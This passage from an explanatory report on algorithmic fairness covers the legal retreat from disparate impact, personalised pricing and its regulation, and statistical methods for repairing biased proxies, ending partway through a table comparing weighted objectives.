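Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. An executive order of April 2025 made it government policy to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible. On 7 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact cases (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the commission's reasons, which were that these claims exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. Auto Remarketing's *Additional insight into FTC's move involving disparate impact from Hudson Cook* (2026) adds that the commission will also stop pursuing claims of "unfair discrimination". This matters for proxies because Massachusetts made a similar argument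 against Earnest, that discrimination was an unfair business practice under state law.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court in Massachusetts. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rouzer reports that the groups want to restore disparate impact, the special credit programmes and the earlier, broader ban on discouraging people from applying, which had, for example, stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and advertising out of black neighbourhoods.

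For now, a borrower's protection depends on the type of loan and the state. Someone refused a mortgage can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB cannot change. That Act generally doesn't cover student or personal loans, so someone refused one of those would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the credit law, or rely on state law.

States can also bring cases. Part of the Massachusetts case against Earnest rested directly on state law, which the federal rule does not repeal. State attorneys general were among those who opposed the rule, arguing that states had relied on strong federal enforcement. One commenter told the CFPB that banks were unlikely to change their compliance programmes much, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. If that is right, many lenders will keep estimating applicants' race and testing for gaps.

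## Personalised prices and the dispute over their objective

Lenders and insurers mostly charge people more when they expect to lose more money on them. Some sellers charge people more because they are willing to pay more. Supporters call this *personalised pricing*, and critics call it *surveillance pricing*. Even if a model's proxies predicted very accurately what each shopper would pay, people would still disagree about whether a seller should use those predictions to maximise its profit.

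In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders distinguishes personalised pricing from *dynamic pricing*, where a price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment. He thinks personalised prices are not yet widespread among mainstream retailers but are becoming more common. Shoppers can rarely tell whether a price is personalised, because they see only their own screens.

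### Estimating what a customer will pay

The construct here is *willingness to pay*, the highest price at which someone would still buy. A seller's files don't contain it, but they do show whether each visitor bought at the price offered, so the usual target variable is whether the visitor bought. The cleanest way to collect the data is to show different prices to randomly chosen visitors. A model can then estimate, for each kind of customer, how quickly sales fall as the price rises.

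The inputs are whatever the seller knows about the visitor. Nordqvist (2026), in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*, lists inputs that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found pricing systems could use, including location, past purchases, the shopper's device, mouse movements and items left in an online basket. A shopper's location can show how far away the nearest rival seller is. Someone who has bought only during sales will probably balk at the full price. A device may indicate income. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* reports that in 2012 the travel site Orbitz listed expensive hotels first for people using Mac computers. This practice, called *steering*, changes the order of the products instead of their prices.

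To turn such estimates into prices, the seller needs each group's *elasticity*, the percentage of sales it would lose if it raised the price by 1%. Suppose an item costs c to supply and sells for p. A 1% increase brings in another 0.01p on each sale, but it also loses ε% of sales, where ε is the elasticity, and each lost sale would have earned p − c. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

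(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

The left side is the markup as a share of the price. If headphones cost $60 to supply, a shop should charge $90 to customers with an elasticity of 3 and $120 to customers with an elasticity of 2. The second group pays $30 more only because it is less likely to go elsewhere.

### One price or two

Suppose a seller with no costs has two equal-sized groups of customers. At price p, the better-off group buys 10 − p units and the poorer group buys 6 − p. With a single price, the seller earns p × (16 − 2p), which is highest at p = 4. If the seller can tell the groups apart, it will charge the better-off group 5 and the poorer group 3.

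*Consumer surplus* is the most customers would have paid minus what they do pay. With straight-line demand like this, each group's surplus is half the square of the number of units it buys.

| | One price of 4 | Prices of 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Profit | 24 + 8 = 32 | 25 + 9 = 34 |
| Surplus of the better-off group | 18 | 12.5 |
| Surplus of the poorer group | 2 | 4.5 |
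| Total consumer surplus | 20 | 17 |

The seller gains 2 and its customers together lose 3. The total falls because one of the eight units goes to someone who values it between 3 and 4 instead of someone who values it between 4 and 5. But the poorer group gains 2.5 while the better-off group loses 5.5. Anyone who thinks money matters at least 2.2 times as much to the poorer group could reasonably prefer the two prices, even without counting the seller's gain.

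Personalised prices help more when a single price would exclude some customers. If the poorer group bought only 3 − p units, a seller limited to one price would charge 5 and sell nothing to that group, because it would earn less overall at a price low enough to attract them. With two prices, the better-off group still pays 5, while the poorer group pays 1.5 and gets a surplus of about 1.1, so nobody is worse off. Theory alone therefore can't show whether personalised pricing helps customers.

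### The ZipRecruiter experiments

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalised prices on customers of ZipRecruiter, an online service that matches job seekers with employers. ZipRecruiter charged small employers $99 a month. Serving one more employer cost it almost nothing, so its revenue was nearly all profit.

In the first experiment, in 2015, ZipRecruiter showed 7,867 new employers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. About 24% signed up at $99 and 18% at $199, so doubling the price reduced sign-ups by only a quarter. The researchers then modelled how each employer's response to price depended on 12 facts it gave when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits on offer, and used the model to compare three ways of setting prices. The table gives the expected results per employer that reached the payment page.

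| Pricing | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One price of $327, the most profitable | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, with no upper limit | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a price cap, personalised prices raised profit by 19% and cut consumer surplus by 25%. In dollars, employers lost about three times as much as ZipRecruiter gained. Even so, 63% of employers would have paid less than $327. The losses fell on a minority who faced much higher prices, in one case $6,292. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price anyone had tested, so they depended on the model's assumptions about demand above that price. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499. A cap at that price removed most of the employers' loss and preserved some of the company's gain.

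The second experiment tested the predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter chose a single price of $249 for comparison because it was similar to prices elsewhere in the industry and meant giving up little profit.

| Price shown | Employers | Share who signed up | Revenue per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 |

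The model had predicted all three revenues to within about $3. Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). Most of the improvement over the old $99 price came from learning that it was far too low, which required no personal data.

The finding that most customers pay less depends on assuming that ZipRecruiter would otherwise have charged everyone $327. No personalised price was below the $99 that the company had been charging. Compared with the $249 price it actually adopted, capped personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

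The effect on welfare also depends on how one adds up the gains and losses. The 25% fall comes from counting a dollar the same whoever gets it. Dubé and Misra also tried two measures that give more weight to customers with little surplus, and on those measures the uncapped prices raised welfare by 1% and 39%. The employers that paid less tended to be small companies with part-time staff, while those that paid more tended to be larger companies with generous benefits.

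Limiting which data a seller can use would not necessarily help a regulator protect customers. In simulations of 62 combinations of the available information, customers as a whole did worse under every combination than with a single price. But prices based on all the information left them with 1.4% more surplus than prices based only on the employer's state, benefits and company type.

Dubé and Misra explain how this can happen with six customers, who would pay $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. A seller with negligible costs and a single price charges $4, makes $12 and leaves customers a surplus of $3. If it can also pick out the $1 customer and the pair who would pay $2 and $3, it charges the three groups $1, $2 and $4. Everyone now buys, profit rises to $17 and customers' surplus rises to $4. If the seller can identify all six, it charges each the most they would pay, and their surplus falls to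 zero. More data can therefore help customers up to a point and then harm them.

These experiments are good evidence that personalised prices can be profitable, which earlier research had given reason to doubt. One study that Dubé and Misra cite estimated that using demographics to set prices at Netflix would raise profits by only 0.8%. The experiments provide less evidence about shoppers, because the customers were companies that could not easily compare quotes and had a reason to describe themselves honestly, since false answers would have brought them unsuitable job candidates. The researchers also did not study how rivals would respond or whether customers would resent the practice once they learned of it.

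### Staples and The Princeton Review

A seller's prices can vary with income or race even when they are based on a commercial input that measures neither. In 2012, the Wall Street Journal found that the office supplier Staples showed people different prices on its website. *How do we feel about "personalized pricing"?* (Seybold, 2012) describes one woman who saw a stapler for $15.79 while another, a few miles away, saw it for $14.29. VentureBeat reported that customers within about 20 miles of a rival's shop got discounts. The Journal tested several explanations, including local income and race, and distance to a rival's shop appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern, according to a passage quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013).

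Distance from a rival's shop is a sensible proxy for willingness to pay, because customers who live near a rival can easily shop there instead. However, ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* notes that people in poorer zip codes tended to see the higher prices. Suppose 80% of people in richer areas but only 50% in poorer areas live near a rival's shop. At the two stapler prices, people in richer areas would pay $14.59 on average and people in poorer areas $15.04, even though the formula does not use income.

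This is the reverse of the two-group example, where the poorer customers got the discount. Willingness to pay depends on both how much money people have and how few alternatives they have. A proxy for money will tend to favour poorer customers, but a proxy for lack of alternatives can penalise them.

ProPublica investigated The Princeton Review, which sells tutoring for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its most expensive online package cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the customer's zip code. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin compared the company's 2015 prices with census data for 26,892 areas. Asian people were 1.8 times as likely as others to live where the company charged more than its lowest price.

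Income doesn't explain the difference. The ratio rose to 2.2 among areas with below-average incomes and was 1.4 among richer areas. In one zip code in Flushing, New York, where about 70% of residents were Asian, the price was $8,400 even though the median household income was $41,884, lower than in most places.

The company answered that its prices reflected local costs and competition, and that it charged the same throughout New York City. Its tutors usually lived near their students, even though it sold the service as online tutoring. Leaving out New York did not change the results much, but the analysis included only race, income and education. Without data on tutors' pay or local competitors, it can't show how much of the gap came from costs and how much from what families would pay.

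The Staples formula would probably not count as proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because distance to a rival's shop is useful for setting prices regardless of who lives nearby. Dubé and Misra cite research which found that sports card dealers used a protected trait directly, treating a customer's minority status as a sign of what the customer would pay.

Neither website seems to have broken the law. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst told ProPublica that charging different prices in different places is generally legal if the seller does not intend to discriminate by race. IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data* reports that the companies the Journal investigated defended themselves by pointing out that shops also adjust prices to local conditions.

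### The case for and against a ban

Defenders of personalised pricing argue that it lets people buy goods they could not afford if everyone paid the same price. Z. John Zhang, a marketing professor, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2026. The CCIA, a technology industry association, adds that sellers can only roughly estimate what a customer will pay, and often charge less than their best guess to avoid losing the sale. It expects price-sensitive customers, who are often poorer, to get most of the discounts.

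The CCIA also argues that personal data can increase competition. A seller that can identify a rival's customers can offer them a discount, which the rival has to match. This is plausible where shoppers have a choice, but the ZipRecruiter experiments can't confirm it, because they involved a single seller. The CCIA cites a trial in which more than 60% of "individual consumers" paid less. That figure matches the ZipRecruiter result, but ZipRecruiter's customers were employers, and they paid less only when compared with a price of $327.

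Critics worry most about customers who have no alternative. The law firm Willkie (2026) lists examples that the FTC considers objectionable, including a food delivery company that charges more when data suggest that a customer can't easily leave home, a hotel that raises its rate for someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more when it sees no rival's app on the customer's phone. These signals are all good proxies for willingness to pay, so the model would be doing what the seller wanted.

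Supporters of a ban also object to the secrecy and the loss of privacy. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City Council, argues that the practice makes the city less affordable (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The council cited an investigation which found that Target's app listed the same television at $499 or $599, depending on whether the shopper was inside a shop.

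A complete ban would also rule out some price differences that most people accept. A student discount works in the same way as the price of 3 in the two-group example, except that students can see the rule and know whether they qualify. This suggests a compromise in which sellers may offer open discounts to broad groups but may not set prices by secretly studying individuals. Sellers could still help many poorer customers, though not those who fit no public category.

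### What American law requires

No federal law specifically bans personalised pricing, and the FTC concedes that it lacks the power to ban it in all circumstances, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*. In August 2026, the commission proposed a narrower policy, under which a company may be breaking the law on unfair and deceptive practices if it bases prices on personal data without clearly telling customers who would reasonably expect otherwise. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson 9.9.2026* (2026) welcomes the proposal and asks for a briefing on it.

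On 28 October, the FTC (2026) announced that it had ordered nine companies to hand over details of their pricing. They are JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target, according to *FTC to probe airlines, gig worker firms over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026). They had 45 days to respond. The inquiry also covers pay, because a company that can estimate the most a passenger will pay may also be able to estimate the least a driver will accept.

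In an earlier inquiry, begun in 2024, the commission questioned eight companies that sold pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The commission's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, closed the inquiry in 2025. The commission now says it learned nothing from those companies about actual pricing decisions. The earlier findings therefore show what the tools can do, but not how many shoppers have paid more because of them.

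Since November 2025, New York State has required companies to notify customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. The notice must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people. The Center for American Progress argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* that disclosure is not enough and that regulators should also limit how companies use the data.

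Seattle became the first American city to enact a ban on surveillance pricing in October 2026. New York City Council followed on 12 November, voting 44 to 5 for a bill with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. According to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, the bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty programmes and lower prices for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not yet signed the bill as of 17 November. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, EPIC, a privacy group that testified for the bill, urges him to sign it.

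New York's state legislature passed a similar ban in June, with some exceptions. California has considered one too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported it in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026). By March 2026, legislators across the country had introduced dozens of bills on privacy and algorithmic pricing. The bans are too recent to show what happens to prices when sellers can no longer use personal data.

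### Renewal prices in the United Kingdom

The UK has restricted one form of willingness-to-pay pricing without banning the use of personal data in pricing. Home and motor insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then charge them more at each renewal. The number of years a customer had stayed was a proxy for willingness to pay, since people who renew without comparing quotes will accept a higher price. Since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, has barred these insurers from charging renewing customers more than they would charge an equivalent new customer.

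Insurers may still seek profit and charge riskier customers more. The rule changes their objective by adding a limit, so they can no longer earn more from a customer just because the customer is loyal.

The two-group example shows how such a rule can leave some customers worse off. If the first group is renewing customers and the second is new ones, a common price of 4 saves renewing customers 1 per unit and costs new customers 1 more per unit. Real insurers also have another reason to raise prices for new customers, because they can no longer recover an introductory discount through higher renewal prices. People who switched insurer every year may therefore pay more, whether or not they are richer than those who stayed. Average premiums before and after 2022 are a poor measure of the rule's effect, because the cost of claims also changes from year to year. A better test compares new and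 renewal quotes for the same risk, along with insurers' profit margins on both.

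## Repairing a conflict by changing the proxy

When people agree on the goal, developers can often keep it and repair the proxy. People disagree about what a seller should aim for when setting personalised prices, but in the health-cost study, hardly anyone disputed that extra care should go to the patients who needed it most. The researchers came closer to that goal just by predicting chronic conditions instead of costs. Developers can also correct the target with a measured sample, combine several targets, predict a slow outcome from early ones, or remove or alter inputs.

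### Correcting a cheap target with a measured sample

A hospital could find out how ill its 500,000 patients are by having a nurse examine each of them, but that would cost too much. It already has everyone's medical bills, which misstate need for some groups. It can examine a few hundred patients, chosen at random, and measure how far off the bills are:

corrected average = average bill for everyone + average of (measured need − bill) in the sample

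In the earlier example, patients in group B cost 800 per chronic condition, but each condition counted as 1,000 of need. If their bills average 2,400 and their need exceeds the bill by an average of 600 in the sample, adding 600 to the average bill gives a corrected figure of 3,000.

The hospital could ignore the bills and use only the examinations, but it would need many more examinations to be as accurate. Suppose need has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2,000, while the gap between need and bill has a standard deviation of 500. With 400 examinations, the typical error is 2,000/√400 = 100 without the bills and 500/√400 = 25 with them. Reducing the error to 25 without the bills would take about 6,400 examinations, or 6,000 more. At $100 each, using the bills saves $600,000.

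*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes two recent methods of this kind, prediction-powered inference and DSL. Neither assumes anything about the errors in the proxy, but both require researchers to know each person's chance of being sampled. For instance, the hospital could examine one in ten patients in group B and one in a hundred in group A, as long as it gave each result from group A ten times the weight of a result from group B.

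The correction will be too small if need exceeds the bill by more among patients who miss the examination than among those who attend. Suppose the average gap is 600 among the 70% of group B who attend and 1,400 among the 30% who don't. The average for the whole group is 840, but the hospital will measure 600. This is likely, because patients who struggle to reach a doctor have low bills and may miss the examination for the same reason.

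The formula also corrects an average, while the hospital has to choose individuals. The hospital could raise every score in group B by a quarter, but a lender that adjusted scores by race would be committing disparate treatment. It is safer to use the sample to compare possible targets or, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest, possible sets of inputs. If the sample is large enough, developers can train the model on the measured outcome itself. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives a low-stakes example from a set of celebrity photographs. People had inconsistently recorded whether each mouth was slightly open, and a model trained on cleaned-up records scored about 10% better on F1, a measure of accuracy, than one trained on the original ones.

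No examination can reveal undetected crimes. For cases like this, *Debiased Inference* proposes combining several imperfect measures. Any such method has to assume something about how the measures' errors are related. For example, if medical bills and diagnoses miss the same patients, their agreement is not evidence that those patients are well.

### Choosing among several reasonable targets

Sometimes no target is clearly right but several are reasonable. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, provide a way to study this choice when there are more candidates than places. The developer trains one model for each target, puts the predictions on a common scale, and combines them into a single score:

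score = α₁ × prediction 1 + α₂ × prediction 2 + …

The weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. The people with the highest scores get the places. A tool in Allegheny County similarly ranks homeless people for housing by adding up each person's predicted chances of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking and four or more emergency visits within a year.

Suppose a programme has two places and five candidates.

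| Candidate | First target | Second target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The first target picks A and B, the second picks C and D, and their average picks B and C. If w is the weight on the first target, C and D get the places when w is below 1/3, B and C when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and A and B when it is above 3/4. So the decision depends on the weight for every candidate except E, who is never picked. With a third place, B and C would get in at any weight, and only the remaining place would depend on it.

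Watson-Daniels and colleagues call people like B and C in the second case *stable*, because every acceptable model makes the same decision about them. They suggest that if few of the selected people are stable, the organisation may need to think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all.

They tested the framework on the public, partly synthetic version of the health-cost data, using the same three targets as the original study and selecting the top 3% of patients. The selected patients' share of most outcomes differed by less than 5 percentage points between models, but the proportion of them who were black differed by more than 10 points. The weights found to select the most black patients were 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for chronic conditions. This is almost the same as using chronic conditions alone, so most of the benefit must come from replacing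 costs rather than from mixing targets.

The choice of target mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers' measure of how many decisions could change was nearly 5% when they varied the weights on the three targets, but only about 1% to 2% when they kept one target and allowed slightly less accurate models of it. When they selected 10% of patients instead of 3%, more than half of those selected were the same under any weights.

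Combining targets requires records of every outcome and a choice of scale. If one target is in dollars and another is a count of illnesses, the dollars will dominate the combined score. Converting both to percentiles prevents this, but then a patient with enormous costs scores little higher than one with high costs. The developer can train a separate model for each outcome and combine the predictions, or combine the outcomes first and train a single model. With linear regression, both approaches give the same ranking, but with other methods they may not.

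Averaging doesn't remove an error that the targets share. If a group has trouble getting any kind of care, its total costs, avoidable costs and diagnoses may all be too low. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study cases in which no target is clearly best. But if one target is known to be biased, dropping it is better than giving it a smaller weight.

### Predicting a slow outcome from early ones

A lender that cares whether a five-year loan is fully repaid has to wait five years to find out. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate a new policy's effect on a long-term outcome by combining several early outcomes. The method needs old records that include both the early and the final outcomes, and a trial of the new policy that recorded the early ones.

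Suppose the lender sends payment reminders to randomly chosen borrowers. It first uses its old loans to predict full repayment from what happened in the first year. Each missed payment lowers the predicted chance of full repayment by 10 percentage points, and taking out another loan elsewhere lowers it by 5. The lender then applies this prediction, the *surrogate index*, to everyone in the trial and compares the averages with and without reminders. If reminders prevent an average of 0.5 missed payments per borrower but lead an extra 20% of borrowers to take out another loan, the estimated effect is

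0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 4 percentage points

This estimate relies on three assumptions. The first is that reminders were assigned at random, or that the data include every other factor that determined who got them. The second, *surrogacy*, is that reminders affect full repayment only through the early outcomes in the index. This is Prentice's condition applied to several early outcomes at once. The third, *comparability*, is that those outcomes predict repayment for new borrowers as well as they did for old ones. The lender can't test these assumptions with the two datasets alone.

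Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The team set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from its early results and the records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares the surrogate index with simply assuming that the average effect so far will last.

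| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index gave an estimate close to the true effect, while the simpler approach gave nearly twice the true effect. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and much of the early gain faded.

The researchers could tell that six quarters was enough only because they already knew the actual effect. After one quarter, the index was far too low, but its standard error of only 0.3 points would have made it look precise. When they used the full data to check the assumptions, surrogacy roughly held after six quarters but comparability did not. Without assuming surrogacy, the data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices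 that have worked in several studies, so that later users don't have to rely on the assumptions alone.

A common reason for failure is a hidden cause that affects both the early and the late outcomes. Borrowers with secure jobs make their early payments and repay in full. A reminder can prompt the early payments but can't give the borrower a secure job, so the index will exaggerate the reminder's effect on full repayment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of this overestimate, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to handle such hidden causes.

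Online companies face the same problem when they run short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who found that a complicated index often does no better than the simplest proxy, the short-term effect on the outcome the company cares about. It cites *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an analysis of Netflix experiments in which decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. The 2023 paper concludes that the chance to run more experiments outweighs the reliability lost by not waiting.

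These results conflict with the California study less than they seem to. The experts mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the right decision, and a company can decide correctly even if it badly misjudges the size of an effect. In California, both methods correctly showed that the programme helped. A surrogate index is more useful when the size of the effect matters, or when the slow outcome has no short-term version. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a test of rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Estimates from a surrogate index matched those from 18 months of actual revenue.

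The experts named pricing, content quality and aggressive charging in games as areas where an early gain is more likely to become a later loss. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned that teams can game an index. If returning to a site after seven days has predicted loyalty, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days, which would increase visits without increasing loyalty. The experts advised running at least a few long experiments to check any index, even though these are expensive and delay improvements for some users.

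### Removing or altering inputs

If the target is biased against a group, a model can pass on the bias only to members it can distinguish from other people. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven public datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data, left the test data unchanged, and kept the protected trait out of the inputs. The table shows four of their eight comparisons. The gap is the difference between groups, in percentage points, in the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model correctly identified.

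| Data and trait | How well the inputs reveal the trait (AUC) | Gap with no outcomes changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS), race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

False records did far more damage where the inputs revealed the trait. When the researchers removed the input most closely linked to marital status from the income data, the gap shrank considerably. Removing the input most closely linked to race from the employment data barely helped, because the inputs there revealed little about race.

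False records can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment data, the model correctly identified fewer people in the advantaged group as well, because it could not distinguish the groups and so spread the error across both. Removing a proxy can likewise reduce a gap partly by making decisions worse for people who were previously judged correctly.

More data on the disadvantaged group does not solve the problem if the recorded outcomes are wrong. When 20% of favourable outcomes were changed, leaving the group out of the training data altogether gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, although several differences were tiny. The experiments rely on the original records being correct, which is doubtful for rearrest.

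Instead of deleting an input, a developer can change it so that it reveals less. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test to find inputs that need this and a method for altering them. Correlation measures the average link between an input and a trait, so it can miss a rare value that reveals the trait almost perfectly. Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value or range of values. It flags the input if the group's share of the people there reaches

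T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of everyone and B is how many times more common the value must be among members than non-members. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group.

In the second step, the developer trains an *adjuster*, a model that uses a person's other inputs to calculate how much to add to or subtract from the flagged input. It learns to make the values that reveal the most about the trait less revealing while changing the input as little as possible. The developer needs data on the trait, or estimates of it, for training but not for new applicants.

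Sharma tried this on Californian census data, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. People whom the census lists as "some other race" were about 12% of the population but 29% of those without a high school diploma, just above the 28% threshold for B = 3. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster reduced the group's highest share at any level of education from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that removal would have lost. Adding enough random noise to reduce that share by a similar amount made education useless to the model.

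The result depends on the choice of B. Sharma used 19 in his tests on artificial data, and at that value the threshold would be about 72% and education would pass unaltered. The test also checks each input separately, so several that pass may still reveal a trait together. It does not consider why an input is useful, which was the better question for insurance prices. Sharma acknowledges that the legal status of adjusted inputs is unsettled. He works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

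An insurer with data on the trait can use the discrimination-free price instead, which keeps the input but removes its proxy effect.

Another option is to build new inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) does this for models trained on past human judgements, such as hiring decisions. Software usually turns an application into a long list of numbers with no clear meaning, some of which may reveal the applicant's group. The paper replaces these with scores on criteria that experts have chosen as relevant to the quality the employer wants. A model given only scores for relevant experience and clear writing has fewer ways to learn that past managers favoured men. It could still give too much weight to a criterion that those managers valued because men tended to meet it.

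### Who bears the cost of a lost input

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule identifies inputs whose removal makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate. Removing any other useful input makes predictions less accurate, and who is harmed depends on the cutoff. Suppose a lender has accurate records and one input that divides applicants into a safer half and a riskier half. The safer half includes 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. With its usual 14% cutoff, the lender approves only the safer half, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B.

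If the risks of default are 8% and 24%, deleting the input gives everyone a score of 16%, and the lender refuses them all. The gap in approval rates disappears, but nobody in group B gains and its 30 safer applicants lose their loans. If the risks are 8% and 18%, everyone scores 13% and the lender approves them all. This helps 70 people in group B and 30 in group A, though 18% of them will default, and the lender's expected profit falls from 4,400 to 1,800. The lender cannot tell from the change in AUC which of these will happen. It has to compare each group's decisions before and after deleting the input.

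### How to tell whether the variable is at fault

A variation on the Oracle Test can show whether changing the proxy will help. Suppose the organisation could observe the construct itself, such as each patient's true need, rather than perfectly predict the target. If the complaint would then disappear, the proxy is at fault, but if it would remain, no proxy will end the conflict. The table lists more checks that developers can carry out.

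| Check | Sign that the variable is at fault | Sign that changing it won't be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people with equal scores on a better measure of the construct | One group has more need or less risk than the other | The groups match, but people still object to the decisions |
| Try another reasonable target | Both sides agree that it comes closer to the goal | Each side prefers the target that favours it |
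| Refit the model with the protected trait included | An input loses much of its weight | The input keeps its weight, but its effect on a group is still in dispute |
| Improve the predictions of the construct | The harm shrinks | The harm stays the same or grows |

The conflict in the health-cost algorithm appears to come from a faulty proxy, so a better proxy could reduce it. This would not help when a hotel charges more to someone travelling to a funeral, because a better estimate of what that guest would pay only makes the overcharge larger. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates also does not come from a faulty proxy if two groups of borrowers really do default at different rates.

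Some conflicts arise from both an inaccurate proxy and competing goals. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, better inputs might have corrected the overpricing of loans to women, but they could not have settled whether prices should reflect black borrowers' higher default rates. An accurate proxy can also become inaccurate as the system optimises it, and developers then need to update it repeatedly.

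Ceccon and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. A group's lower rate of recorded success could reflect biased records or a real difference, and these require different repairs. The best way to find out is to measure the construct in a sample and compare the results with the records. Where nobody can collect such a sample, any diagnosis is provisional.

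## Repairing a conflict by changing the objective

When two groups of borrowers actually default at different rates, a better proxy won't make a lender's most profitable decisions equal across the groups. Someone has to decide how much profit the lender should give up to narrow the gap between them, and write that decision into the objective.

### A limit or a price

There are two standard ways to change the objective. A *constrained objective* maximises profit subject to a limit on the gap between groups. A *weighted objective* maximises a sum of profit and equality, with each unit of equality counted as a stated amount of profit.

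Both need a measure of the gap. A common one is the *approval ratio*, the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the other group. In the earlier example, with rates of 50% and 70%, the ratio is 0.71. Suppose a lender is choosing among three models and values each 0.01 of the ratio at w, in the same units as profit.

| Model | Profit | Approval ratio | Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
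|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.70 | 107 | 135 | 170 |
| Second | 98 | 0.80 | 106 | 138 | 178 |
| Third | 90 | 0.90 | 99 | 135 | 180 |

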